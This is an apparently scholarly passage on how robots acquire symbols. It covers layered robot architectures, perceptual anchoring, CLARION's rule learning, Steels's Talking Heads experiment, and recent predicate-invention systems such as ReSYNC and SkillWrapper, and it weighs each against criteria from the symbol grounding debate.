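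Text-only models therefore support the fifth premise of the grounding argument as it applies to recognition, but weaken it for almost everything else people do with words. The shapes in an unfamiliar game are the best candidates for symbols a model has acquired without being told about them. Any such symbols usually last only as long as the model's record of the game, because playing does not change the network's connection strengths.

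## Architectures that join a symbolic layer to a reactive one

Soar can combine symbols but depends on people to supply them, while Brooks's robots responded quickly to the world but had no symbols to combine. Joining the two looks like an obvious remedy, and Serov reports a common assumption that machines as intelligent as people will come from combining symbolic and non-symbolic processing. Robot builders joined the two kinds of system around 1990 for practical reasons, and the combination worked well enough to become standard. Whether it helps a machine acquire symbols depends on what passes between the two parts and who decides that.

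### Three layers

Tooth, a small robot completed in 1989, could find foam coffee cups, pick them up and carry them to a light. It did this in dozens of trials without failing, but giving it a different job meant rewriting its control program. Gat, who built robots at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how at least three groups, working more or less independently, solved this problem in much the same way.

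Gat explains the solution in terms of internal state, the information a program keeps over time. A planner's model of the world can go out of date while the planner is still working. If one step of the plan goes wrong, the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome", because somebody has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop button. A reactive robot largely avoids this problem by storing almost no information, but a bad sensor reading can easily mislead it. For example, a smooth wall can reflect a sonar pulse away from the robot, so that the wall seems to vanish. A robot that remembered the wall from a moment earlier would be less likely to drive into it.

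The three-layer architecture gives each kind of state its own component, and all three components run at the same time:

- The controller connects sensors to motors and stores little or nothing. It has a library of hand-written behaviours, such as following a wall.
- The sequencer remembers the recent past. It chooses which behaviour the controller should run, checks what happened and responds if something went wrong, but it does not search through possible futures.
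- The deliberator predicts the future. It does slow work such as planning, and the controller may change behaviour several times before the deliberator finishes.

Gat requires the controller's behaviours to detect their own failures, since nobody can write behaviours that never fail. If a wall-following behaviour detects that it has lost the wall, the sequencer can try something else. The upper layers choose and adjust behaviours without interfering with their internals, which avoids a weakness of Brooks's subsumption architecture. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone found in experiments with subsumption that even a small change to a low-level behaviour could force them to redesign the whole controller.

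### "Bring the mug"

Suppose the kitchen robot has three layers, and somebody asks it to bring the mug. The request becomes a goal for the planner, at(mug1, table). The planner's model contains in(mug1, sink), so the planner plans to go to the sink, grasp mug1, go to the table and put mug1 down.

For the first step of the plan, the sequencer switches on a behaviour that drives the robot towards a point while avoiding obstacles. If a chair is in the way, the controller steers round it without involving the other layers. At the sink, the sequencer switches on a behaviour that moves the hand towards an object and closes the fingers. If the fingers close on nothing, the sequencer opens them, shifts the robot slightly and tries again. After several failures it stops, and the planner might look for another mug.

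The planner can move on to the next step only when holding(mug1) is true. The hand does not produce statements like this. It produces numbers, such as the distance between the fingers and the current in the motor that closes them. A programmer therefore has to write a rule to translate them, for example:

- If the fingers are between 1 and 9 centimetres apart and the motor current is above 0.5 amps, holding(mug1) is true.

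Here sensor readings become the planner's predicates. The rule works if the mug is the only thing in the sink. If the robot picks up a small saucepan by the handle, the rule still makes holding(mug1) true, and the robot delivers the saucepan. The programmer could add a condition about weight or shape, but it too would come from the programmer's idea of how mugs differ from saucepans. The statement in(mug1, sink) needs a similar rule to identify one part of a camera image as the mug and another as the sink.

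Gat's robot Alfred shows that such a robot can work well while still depending on a person for a symbol. In a 1993 contest, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map and partial information about where the coffeepot was, but it did not know its own starting position. It followed a wall and recorded each turn until the sequence of turns matched only one place on the map, then planned a route through the coffeepot's possible locations. One person wrote all the contest software in three days, and Alfred was the only robot to complete the event. But its twelve sonar sensors could not detect a coffeepot, so a person supplied that predicate during the run, by telling Alfred when a coffeepot was nearby, instead of writing a rule for it beforehand.

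Gat acknowledges that the three-layer architecture "largely ignores" sensor processing, learning and world modelling. A new symbol would have to come from these.

### Anchoring

A robot cannot carry out a command to grasp mug1 until something connects the symbol mug1 with a particular patch of the camera image. Saffiotti (2004), in *Perceptual Anchoring*, notes that engineers typically solved this problem separately for each system and that the solution was "hidden in the code". Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined the problem in general terms and identified three operations that a solution needs. "Find" connects a symbol to sensor data, "track" keeps the connection up to date while the object is in view, and "reacquire" restores it after the object has been out of sight. They illustrated the definition with a pilotless aircraft that monitored traffic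 and a robot that navigated offices.

The connection depends on what Coradeschi and Loutfi call the predicate grounding relation, a table in which each entry links a predicate to something the sensors can measure and to a value of that measurement. The kitchen robot's table might link "blue" to hues between 200 and 250 degrees and "tall" to heights above 12 centimetres. To find "the tall blue mug", the robot would measure the objects in view and look for one whose measurements match. Anchoring uses this table, but Coradeschi and Loutfi say explicitly that anchoring is not concerned with how a property like "blue" gets its grounding.

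A robot can still do a lot with such a table. *Have another look*, by Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, uses examples from a rescue project in which a robot had to find dangerous gas bottles in a burnt building. Suppose the robot is looking for b1, a green gas bottle with a mark on it, and the camera shows two green bottles with no visible mark. Both partly match the description. The software interrupts the main plan and turns the uncertainty into a new planning problem with three hypotheses: the mark is on one bottle, it is on the other, or neither bottle has it. The planner then works out where the robot should go to see the bottles from other sides. Once only one hypothesis remains, the robot connects b1 to the right bottle and returns to its original plan.

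This goes beyond what Soar could do when its symbols left out an important difference. If two bottles match the whole description of an object that should be unique, the software can detect that the description is inadequate and that looking again will not help. Broxvall and colleagues say that the description then needs to be more precise, but not how the robot could make it so. Another predicate from the table might distinguish the bottles. If none does, the robot needs a new one, and anchoring provides no way to create it. The robot's camera also recognised only objects that matched predefined patterns.

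### CLARION's rules from experience

CLARION, a cognitive architecture developed by Ron Sun, gets its explicit rules from skills it has learned by trial and error. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) contrasts it with theories such as Anderson's, in which skills start from facts. The paper cites experiments in which people learned complex tasks without being able to state the rules they were using. In one experiment, people's explicit knowledge improved along with their performance but lagged behind it.

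CLARION has two levels. The bottom level is a neural network that estimates how good each possible action would be, and the top level is a set of if-then rules. Sun and colleagues compared the model with people steering a simulated submarine through a minefield, using gauges for fuel, range, bearing and sonar in seven directions, and found that the two matched in several respects. The model learns in five steps:

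1. It observes the current situation, x, and chooses an action, a. The choice depends on the network's estimate, Q(x, a), on any rules that apply, and on chance.
2. It observes the new situation, y, and any reward, r. It then adjusts the network to bring Q(x, a) closer to r + γ max Q(y, b), which is the reward plus the value of the best next action, b, reduced by a factor γ because that value lies in the future.
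3. If r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) is above a threshold, the action counts as successful. If no rule covers the case, CLARION creates one. The condition lists the current value of every input, and the action is a.
4. It counts how often the action succeeds (PM) and fails (NM) when the rule's condition holds. It keeps the same counts for slightly different conditions, which accept one more or one fewer value of some input.
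5. It uses the counts to widen the rule, narrow it or delete it.

To compare two conditions, A and B, CLARION calculates:

IG(A, B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

Suppose a rule for turning left has succeeded 8 times and failed twice, which gives 9/12, or 0.75. Across all situations, turning left has succeeded 15 times and failed 25 times, which gives 16/42, or about 0.38. The rule's advantage is log₂(0.75/0.38), or about 0.98. If this is above the threshold, CLARION checks whether to widen the rule. A version that accepts one more sonar reading has succeeded 13 times and failed 3 times, which gives 14/18, or about 0.78. This is slightly higher than 0.75, so the wider version replaces the original.

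*The Action-Centered Subsystem*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, gives a simpler example, in which an X appears in one of four positions in the repeating order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. CLARION's first rule might be that 4 follows 1, 2, 3, 2, 3. By widening the rule, it can learn that the first item in that sequence does not matter, and then that the third does not either.

Nobody tells CLARION which positions matter, so the conditions it learns are new in the sense that they group situations in ways no designer chose. CLARION keeps these groupings because they help it act. The tabletop robot learned "orange" in a similar way, but from a teacher's labels instead of rewards.

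CLARION's rules use only features that designers supply. Designers define each input as a dimension with a set of possible values, such as the reading from one sonar direction. Widening a rule adds a value to its condition and narrowing it removes one, but neither can add a dimension. Because a condition lists the acceptable values for each gauge separately, a single rule of this form cannot represent that a mine is closer on the left than on the right. CLARION would need many rules to cover the different pairs of readings, unless a designer added an input for the difference.

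In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models*, Killian and Sun (2025) put a language model in CLARION's bottom level. Their method extracts rules about short sequences of words, and they are testing it by predicting people's personalities from essays those people wrote. It could make the system's predictions easier to explain, but people had already supplied the words that make up the rules.

### Harnad and the newsgroup

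Harnad proposed a hybrid himself, but he objected to the expectation that researchers working down from symbols would eventually meet researchers working up from the senses, which he called "hopelessly modular". In his model, the perceptual filters also constrain how symbols combine, so the symbols never form a separate module. A three-layer robot has no such constraint, so an engineer could replace the rule for holding(mug1) with one that detects saucepans, and the planner would continue as before.

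In 1989 Harnad debated symbol grounding on comp.ai, an artificial intelligence newsgroup. James Salsman of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on Soar, suggested that symbol grounding was no problem. He posted a diagram in which signals from the outside world went into a buffer, then into EPAM, and finally into Soar. EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer, was a model of learning developed in the late 1950s by Herbert Simon and Edward Feigenbaum. It learned to tell things apart by sorting them through a branching series of tests. Harnad dismissed the diagram as naive "hook-em-all-up-together" modularism.

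Salsman (1989), in *Re: Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that EPAM did exactly what Soar needed, which was to turn sensory signals into symbols. He added that both had survived years of scientific scrutiny and that EPAM matched human data on response times and forgetting. He called the combination "functional composition", meaning that the output of one function becomes the input of the next.

Functions do compose this way, but only if somebody makes sure EPAM produces the symbols that Soar's rules test for. Salsman also didn't describe a way for Soar to send corrections back to EPAM. If EPAM sorted a heavy block and a light one into the same class and Soar's plan then failed, EPAM would not learn to separate them. Harnad's objection is strong against a one-way chain like this, but weaker against modules in general, because modules can exchange corrections. The tabletop robot's colour classifier,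 for example, was outside Soar's core, yet it learned from the instructor's corrections.

*A Grounded Layered Architecture with Integrated Reasoning* describes a design that joins a symbol system to a behaviour-based one. It spreads reasoning and perception across three levels instead of attaching senses to a central reasoner. Each level has its own kind of representation, however, so the design still needs a way to translate between them.

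### The engineer's reply

An engineer can reply that a working interface is enough, since Alfred, the office robot, the traffic aircraft and the robot that looked for gas bottles all did their jobs without having to invent a category. Gat also suggested that both sides had been looking for a single principle behind intelligence. For years researchers assumed that planning was sufficient, and when this turned out to be false, some concluded that planning was unnecessary. Gat thought that intelligence probably relies on a mixture of techniques, and that three layers are a good way to organise them.

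This is a good answer for a robot whose designers know in advance what it will meet, but it is less convincing for robots in people's homes. Taniguchi and colleagues discuss a robot that hands over a cup when somebody says "give me the cup". They want the robot to learn how the words relate to its movements, using general methods instead of an interface made for cups. Because human symbols change, a fixed table would gradually stop matching how the people around the robot use them.

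### Language models above learned controllers

In robots built since 2025, a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images, often replaces the planner. A second neural network, trained on recordings of people operating robots, replaces the hand-written behaviours. Nobody has to write a rule for holding(mug1), because the vision-language model can be used to determine from images whether the robot has the mug. Developers have tried several ways of connecting the two networks.

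*Hi Robot* (2025), by Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues working with the company Physical Intelligence, connects the two layers with words. About once a second, the upper model looks at the camera images and the person's request and writes a short command, such as one to pick up a cup. The lower model turns the command into movements. People had divided the training recordings into short skills and labelled each one, so the commands use the labellers' vocabulary. Training teaches both models to use this vocabulary but does not change it. Using words lets the robot accept corrections in ordinary language. If somebody says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing a table, the upper model can change the next command.

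In *HAMSTER* (2025), by Yi Li and colleagues, the upper model produces a rough path across the camera image as a series of coordinates, with marks for opening and closing the gripper. The lower network follows the path, using depth information to work out the movements in three dimensions. This lets the upper model point to an object that is hard to describe. But the developers chose the format and trained the two networks separately, so problems with movement could not change what the upper model sends. A path to a mug also does not stand for mugs when there is no mug in the picture.

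Helix, a system for humanoid robots that the company Figure announced in February 2025, uses a vector to join two networks. A vision-language model runs seven to nine times a second and sends the vector, a list of numbers, to a smaller network that controls the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of recordings. When the movements were wrong, training adjusted the smaller network and, through the vector, the larger one. Errors in action therefore changed the interface, which is the kind of correction missing from Salsman's diagram. If the robot had to grip upright and upside-down mugs differently, training could make the vector reflect the difference even if nobody had a word for it.

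A distinction inside such a vector is still not a symbol. The vector has no separate token for "upside down" that the robot could store, put into a plan for later or combine with "in the sink". The words in *Hi Robot* can be used in all these ways, but people supplied them. So neither system combines symbols with an interface that learning can reshape, though this trade-off may not be necessary.

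Combining the two approaches gives a robot most of what each lacked. It can accept new tasks, plan for things it cannot currently see, respond quickly and recover from failures. It can also detect that its description fits too many objects, as the gas-bottle software did, but it still needs a way to turn such a failure into a new term. The kitchen robot would have to discover that the mugs it failed to fill had something in common, create a token for them and give the token to its planner. Some robots have learned predicates of their own from the results of their actions.

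## Robots that form symbols from their own experience

Suppose the kitchen robot can open cupboards, grasp mugs and pour, but its planner has no terms for describing a kitchen. The robot can still learn when each skill works by trying it in different situations. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) built a theory of symbols on this ability, arguing that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs for planning.

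### Symbols from skills

In this theory, a skill is a program that controls the robot until it finishes an action, such as opening a cupboard. A state is everything the robot measures at one moment, including its position, the angles of its joints and its camera data. Every skill has two properties that matter for planning:

- The precondition set contains all the states in which the robot can run the skill.
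- The effect distribution gives the states in which the robot may find itself afterwards, and how likely each one is.

A symbol is a name for a set of states, together with a test of whether the current state belongs to the set. For example, a symbol for an open cupboard covers every state in which the door is open, wherever the robot's arms are.

A robot needs these particular symbols to check whether it can carry out a plan, such as opening the cupboard and then grasping a mug. It can be sure of opening the cupboard if every state it might start from is in the precondition set for opening, and of then grasping the mug if every state that opening might produce is in the precondition set for grasping. Longer plans repeat the same comparison at each step. Konidaris and colleagues prove that these comparisons are enough to decide whether a robot can carry out a plan, and that any other test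 that is always right must be equivalent to them. The symbols leave out the cupboard's colour unless it affects a skill.

A robot that learns these sets from experience gets their boundaries slightly wrong. In a simulated playroom, such errors could make a workable plan look impossible, so Konidaris and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. For example, if a robot can certainly open the cupboard, has a 90 per cent chance of being able to grasp after opening it, and has an 80 per cent chance of being able to pour after grasping, its probability of being able to complete the plan is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

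This calculation assumes that the chance of pouring depends only on the robot having just grasped a mug. That could be false. The 80 per cent might be an average over mugs from the table, which the robot takes by the handle, and mugs from the cupboard, which it takes by the rim. If it can pour after only half the grasps from the cupboard, the true figure is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Splitting grasping into two skills, one for the table and one for the cupboard, solves this because the starting state no longer matters within each skill. Konidaris and colleagues also accept a weaker condition, in which the starting state may affect where the hand ends up, as long as it does not affect the chance of running the next skill.

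Most skills change only part of the world. Opening a cupboard does not move a mug on the table, so the software groups the measurements that always change together and makes separate symbols for each group. The planner can then combine a symbol for the door with a symbol for the hand.

### The bottle and the bright light

Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on Anathema Device, a wheeled robot with two arms and a depth camera. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch that turned on a bright light inside the cupboard. The robot had ten skills: driving to the cupboard or the cooler, opening and closing each of them, turning the switch on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle.

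The robot ran its skills 167 times and recorded the state before and after each run, along with which skills it could use. Each state consisted of 30 numbers: 15 that summarised the depth images, three for the robot's position in the room and 12 for the joints of its arms. From these records, the software produced 12 planning rules. In one rule, if symbol1, symbol3 and symbol4 are true, opening the cupboard makes symbol5 true and symbol4 false. The researchers were able to interpret this rule by looking at the states that each symbol stood for. It means that the robot must be at the cupboard with its arms folded and the door closed, and that the door is open afterwards.

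The rules included a fact that no one had programmed into the skills. When the light was on, the camera could not see into the cupboard well enough for the robot to pick up the bottle or put it down there. The learned rules for both actions therefore required the switch to be off. The robot had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because a bottle that was neither in the cooler nor in its hand had to be there.

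A standard planner used these rules to find plans for moving the bottle in each direction, taking 5 and 4 milliseconds. To take the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, Anathema opened the cooler but left the bottle there. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door, and only then went back for the bottle. This order was necessary because the robot could not open the cupboard while holding the bottle, and the open door blocked the switch. The rules also contained errors. One rule gave a 4 per cent chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the light switch, because the image-compression software had made a mistake in a single recording.

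Anathema's symbols do well on the five conditions. The robot could use the symbol for an open cupboard while it was at the cooler, combine it with other symbols in a rule, and act on it successfully. The symbol was also new, though the researchers had given the robot some help. They had stuck printed markers on the objects, and the skill for opening the cupboard could run when the robot saw the markers by the door handle. The robot therefore had a signal close to "the door is closed", although the symbols themselves came from the depth images, not the markers.

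Recognition is the weakest point. The robot could recognise on a new occasion that this cupboard was open, but symbol5 did not apply to any other cupboard. It worked like a whole statement about one object, not like a predicate such as open(x). Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that a robot in an office building would have to learn separately about picking up each object in each place. They left finding symbols that generalise to later research.

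They also point out that a robot with different skills would need different symbols. A robot that drives to the middle of each wall needs symbols for walls, while one that follows walls until it reaches a corner needs symbols for corners. If the kitchen robot can pour only into upright mugs, it will learn to tell them from upside-down ones by trying to pour, without a teacher. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest in their 2018 survey that concepts first evolved in a similar way. An animal that repeats an action in varied circumstances can learn what the action requires and what it achieves, and signs come only at the end of this development.

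### Categories from sight, touch and sound

A robot can also form categories by finding which properties of objects tend to occur together. In their 2015 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues describe a robot that Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai and others used for this. Without being told what the objects were, the robot grasped each one several times to record the pressure on its hand, turned it in front of a camera, and shook it next to a microphone.

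The software used an adapted form of a topic model, a statistical method for sorting documents by subject. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The model puts words like "goal" and "referee" in the same topic because they often appear in the same documents, and it needs no information about their meaning. Nakamura's version treats objects as documents and categories as topics. Instead of words, it counts typical readings from each sense, such as a patch of a certain texture, a certain pressure or a certain sound.

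To fit such a model, a program commonly starts by assigning every reading to a category at random. It then goes through the readings repeatedly, tending to move each one to a category that already contains many readings of the same type and many from the same object. The categories gradually come to match combinations of look, feel and sound that occur together.

The robot can then use what it perceives with one sense to predict what it will perceive with another. Suppose each object belongs to one of two equally common categories. Objects in category 1 look transparent 60 per cent of the time and make a sloshing sound 50 per cent of the time. For category 2, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. If a new object looks transparent, category 1 is three times as likely as category 2, so its probability is 0.75. The probability that the object will slosh is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. If the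 robot shakes it and hears sloshing, the probability of category 1 rises to 0.94.

In the original version, a person had to set the number of categories, but a later version estimated it from the data. Other versions found categories within categories, such as plastic bottles among water containers, or formed categories for properties like "soft" and "green" by giving more weight to some senses.

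Taniguchi and colleagues report that the robot's categories were similar in content and estimated number to those people formed from the same kinds of household object, but they give no figure for the agreement. They conclude that a robot can form human-like categories without human language because the sensory data already have a structure. The result may depend partly on the objects, since manufacturers make bottles, cups and soft toys in distinct kinds. Objects that don't come in distinct kinds, such as stones, would be a harder test.

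### Finding words in speech

The robot also needs names for its categories. To learn them from speech, it has to work out where each word begins and ends, because people don't leave gaps between words. Infants face the same problem. In an experiment by Jenny Saffran, eight-month-olds found the words in a stream of speech using only the statistics of its sounds. The next sound is easier to predict within a word than at the end of one.

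Word-finding programs use the same regularity. Suppose a robot hears "lookatthemug", "themugishot" and "wheresthecup". The program compares ways of dividing these strings and chooses divisions that reuse the same pieces, so "the" and "mug" become words. The language models that Taniguchi and colleagues describe also give a small probability to every possible string of sounds, so the program can accept new words and needs no fixed vocabulary.

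The object a robot is holding gives it more evidence about which sounds form words. If one string of sounds keeps occurring when it handles mugs, that string is probably a word for them. Takaya Araki and colleagues alternated between dividing speech into words and grouping objects into categories, using the results of each to improve the other. The words became more accurate, but accuracy fell when the robot misheard individual sounds more often. A robot that sometimes mishears "mug" as "mud" or "bug" will count three words. Nakamura later combined speech recognition, word-finding and categorisation in one model so that each could correct the others. Another program found a complete list of words directly from recordings, but the recorded speech contained only vowels.

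The categories meet the requirements of being new and recognisable. A learned word can stand for mugs when none are in sight, and the robot can use it to recall how a mug looks and sounds. The robot can name objects and predict sensations, so its symbols are effective to that extent. But these models do not combine the symbols into statements. A robot that has learned "mug" and "soft" with them cannot represent that the mug is not soft, or use either word in a plan.

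### Talking Heads

Taniguchi's robots learned words that people already used. Steels wanted agents to create the words as well. In his Talking Heads experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001, software agents controlled pairs of movable cameras pointed at a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. The agents could travel over the internet between cameras in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London, Cambridge and elsewhere. In each round, two of them played a guessing game:

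1. Both agents look at the same part of the whiteboard. Software separates the shapes from the background and measures properties such as position, size and colour.
2. The speaker chooses one shape and looks for a category that fits it and none of the others in view.
3. The speaker says its preferred word for that category. If it has no word, it can make one up.
4. The listener looks up its own category for the word, finds the shape that fits, and points to it.
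5. If the listener is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category, and weaken competing links.
6. If the listener is wrong or does not know the word, the speaker points to the shape. The listener then finds a category that would single it out, and links the word to that.

The agents made their categories by dividing ranges of measurements. Suppose horizontal position runs from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and an agent has divided it at 0.5. It can distinguish a shape at 0.2 from one at 0.8, but not a shape at 0.3 from one at 0.4. When it fails, it divides the lower half at 0.25, which leaves both shapes in the same category. Later it divides the range from 0.25 to 0.5 at 0.375, which separates them. The agents decided where to put the boundaries, using measurements the designers provided.

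A simpler game, the naming game, shows how a group can come to share a word when nobody is in charge. The agents already agree on the object and need only a name for it. If the listener does not know the speaker's word, it adds the word to its list. If it knows the word, both agents delete every other word for that object. Suppose agent A invents "wabo" and says it to B. C, who has heard nothing, invents "fimi" and says it to A, who now knows both words. A says "fimi" to B, so B knows both as well. Then B says "wabo" to A, who knows it, and both drop "fimi". When A next says "wabo" to C, C adds it to "fimi". When C says "wabo" to B, C drops "fimi" too, and all three now use "wabo". In a large group, a word that is slightly more common succeeds more often, which makes it more common still.

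The guessing game is harder because pointing shows which shape the speaker meant, but not why it chose that word. If the speaker says "wabo" for a shape that is red and on the left, the listener might link the word to the wrong property. It will discover the mistake when it meets a red shape on the right. But if the red shapes are always on the left, the two agents can keep succeeding while using the word to mean different things.

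By Steels's count, the agents produced about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, with a core vocabulary of about 100 words for ideas such as "up", "left", "red" and "large". Members of the public could also influence the words, so the agents did not create the vocabulary entirely on their own.

Steels claimed in 2008, on the basis of experiments like these, that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He argued that the agents, unlike Shakey, develop their own categories, ways of recognising members of those categories, and words.

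The claim holds for a good part of what Harnad asked, since an agent's word is linked to shapes, not just to other words, and the agent can apply it wrongly. But Taniguchi and colleagues, who admired the paper, still concluded in 2015 that nobody had found a clear solution. Müller's argument about goals also applies, since the agents tried to succeed only because Steels programmed them to raise their scores. This matters less for the easy problem of meaning, because the game provides a standard of right and wrong use no matter who set it up.

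A more practical objection is that the software separated and measured the shapes before the agents began. Brooks thought this was the hard part, and it is much easier on a whiteboard than in a kitchen. The words also had little use outside the game. They met the requirements that a symbol be recognisable and effective in communication, and they were largely new. But every round was about shapes in view, so the agents never had to refer to anything absent, and they did not use their words to make plans.

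### Learning a predicate from a failure

Recent work on predicate invention gives robots new predicates that a planner can use. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes ReSYNC, a system that invents predicates when a robot's plans fail. The robot starts with skills, predicates and planning rules that are adequate for easy tasks. In one simulation, it can fetch a hammer, but its rules are correct only if it can always reach the hammer. This condition fails when the robot encounters a closed drawer.

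ReSYNC responds by first learning a new skill through trial and error in simulation. The skill, in this case pulling the drawer open, gets the robot into a state from which its old plan works. ReSYNC then looks for a predicate that would let the planner use the skill. It trains a neural network to classify states so that each skill's results become predictable, and one of the classifiers it finds corresponds to what the researchers call IsOpen.

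In the training tasks, every successful pull ended with a hammer in an open drawer, so the robot could not tell from these examples whether the openness or the hammer mattered. ReSYNC therefore creates more simulated scenes with other objects, including drawers that are open but empty. Without these scenes, performance in the first stage of training dropped by 10 to 36 per cent, depending on the simulation.

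Li and colleagues compared ReSYNC with a method that had learned the same recovery skills but used them only after a failure. ReSYNC succeeded in 95 per cent of drawer tasks like those used in training, compared with 68 per cent for the other method. On new combinations of the same elements, the figures were 96 and 1 per cent. With a predicate for openness, the planner could work out in advance that the robot should open the drawer while its hand was free. Across four simulations, ReSYNC averaged 70 per cent on new combinations. On a real robot arm, it learned to free a block from the corner of a box, then planned to do this before trying to fit the block into a tower.

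The predicates had to be updated as the robot learned new skills. When it learned to push blocks aside, it sometimes nudged a drawer as well, and the old classifier for openness became unreliable. Li and colleagues therefore retrained old classifiers at each new stage. In a simulation of stacking blocks, the success rate on new tasks was 84 per cent with retraining and 47 per cent without it.

ReSYNC's new predicates satisfy all five conditions, at least in the settings where Li and colleagues tested them. Unlike Anathema's symbol5, IsOpen applies to any drawer and combines with the robot's other predicates. But IsOpen may not mean exactly what people mean by "open". *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that predicates from the method ReSYNC builds on are hard to interpret because each is a neural network.

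### Predicates that a language model proposes

A vision-language model can propose predicates that people understand, because it uses human language. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with skills but no predicates. The robot tries out sequences of skills, and the software prompts the model for a new predicate only when the existing ones cannot explain what happened.

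This occurs when the rules predict that a skill will work on two occasions but it works on only one of them, or when a success and a failure of the same skill produce the same change in the robot's predicates. The first would happen if the kitchen robot tried to fill two mugs that its predicates described identically, and one was upside down. SkillWrapper would then give the model GPT-5 the images from both attempts and request a predicate that distinguishes them, and GPT-5 might propose "is upright". SkillWrapper keeps a proposed predicate only if it helps to explain all the attempts so far. GPT-5 also judges from images whether each predicate is true.

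SkillWrapper tests whether its symbols have left out a difference that matters, which Soar had no general way to detect. Yang and colleagues evaluated SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with five skills. Some of the problems were unsolvable, and the last column shows how often each method correctly returned no plan for them.

| Source of the predicates | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
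|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5, asked for predicates without paired successes and failures | 23% | 2% | 63% |

The last column is weak evidence by itself, because a version that chose its training actions at random also scored 100 per cent there while solving almost nothing else. GPT-5 alone is a more informative comparison. It did much worse when it had no contrasting attempts to explain, so the robot's experience contributed a great deal.

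Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, present UniPred, a system that uses a language model mainly for rough guesses. UniPred asks the model which of the robot's actions might make a new predicate true or false, then trains a classifier on recorded demonstrations to fit the guess. If the classifier cannot fit the data, UniPred reports this to the language model, which revises its guess. In one task, the robot had to pack toys into a box before wiping a table. It learned from demonstrations with two toys, and the tests included three toys in varied places. UniPred succeeded two to four times as often as methods that relied on a pre-trained model alone, and learned three to four times as fast as methods that relied only on data.

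*ExoPredicator* (2025) describes a method that relies less on the language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes a set of predicates once, after seeing the first demonstrations. The software then selects the subset that lets a planner find plans like the successful demonstrations with the least computation.

Such predicates meet the five conditions about as well as "mug" does in a model that takes images. The token combines with others and guides plans, and the robot recognises new cases with its camera, although in SkillWrapper, GPT-5 does the recognising. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* argues that such models can be unreliable when they judge a complicated predicate in one step, and proposes building it from simpler ones that are easier to check. The language model had already learned the category from people, so it is new only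 to the robot.

### What the designers still supplied

None of these systems started from nothing:

| System | Supplied by the designers | Found by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Anathema | Ten skills, a test of when each could run, markers on objects, the choice of training actions | Which states to group together, and which groups matter for each skill |
| Nakamura's robot | Ways of handling objects, types of sensory reading, and at first the number of categories | The members of each category, and later the number of categories |
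| Talking Heads | Software that separates and measures shapes, the rules and aim of the game | The boundaries of categories, and most of the words |
| ReSYNC | Starting skills, predicates and rules, a planned series of tasks, a signal for failure and the object responsible | A new skill, and the predicate needed to plan with it |
| UniPred | Skills, object types, demonstrations, predicates for goals and fixed properties, a language model | Further predicates, and classifiers for them |
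| SkillWrapper | Skills, object types, a signal for success or failure, GPT-5 | When it needs a new predicate, and which proposals to keep |

On a strict reading, all of these systems fail the zero semantical commitment condition, which forbids built-in or external meanings. Those that begin with predicates or use a language model clearly do. Talking Heads comes closest to meeting it, because measuring shapes and pointing at them could count as the perceptual and procedural abilities that Taddeo and Floridi allow. But the agents' aim came from Steels, and on Müller's reading the condition forbids that too. Anathema's skills could also count as procedural abilities, but each came with a purpose and a test that a person had written. Nakamura's robot was given no labels, but Taddeo and Floridi reject even networks that group unlabelled data.

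A more useful question is whether the system started with the symbol it is supposed to have acquired. One way to check is to imagine the same system in different surroundings. Nakamura's software would form different categories in a workshop than it did in a home. Without the bright light, Anathema's rules for picking up the bottle would not include the switch. Shakey's software, in contrast, would have had the same five classes of entity in any building. By this test, it is fair to build in the senses, the rules of the game and general methods of grouping, which are comparable to what an infant inherits.

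The markers on Anathema's objects are a less fair form of help, because they already distinguished an open cupboard from a closed one. GPT-5 helps differently, like a teacher who knows the words for almost everything the robot might meet. SkillWrapper's robot discovers that it needs to distinguish upright mugs from upside-down ones, but it takes the distinction itself from people, so it passes the test of newness but not Steels's stricter standard.

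ReSYNC's starting predicates break the zero semantical commitment condition, but they did not include openness, so it is fair to supply them to a robot that has to acquire that symbol. ReSYNC also reduces the dependence on supplied skills, which is the most important item in the table. If symbols come from skills, a robot whose designers write all its skills can form only the symbols those skills require. ReSYNC's robot learned to pull a drawer open before it needed a predicate for open drawers.
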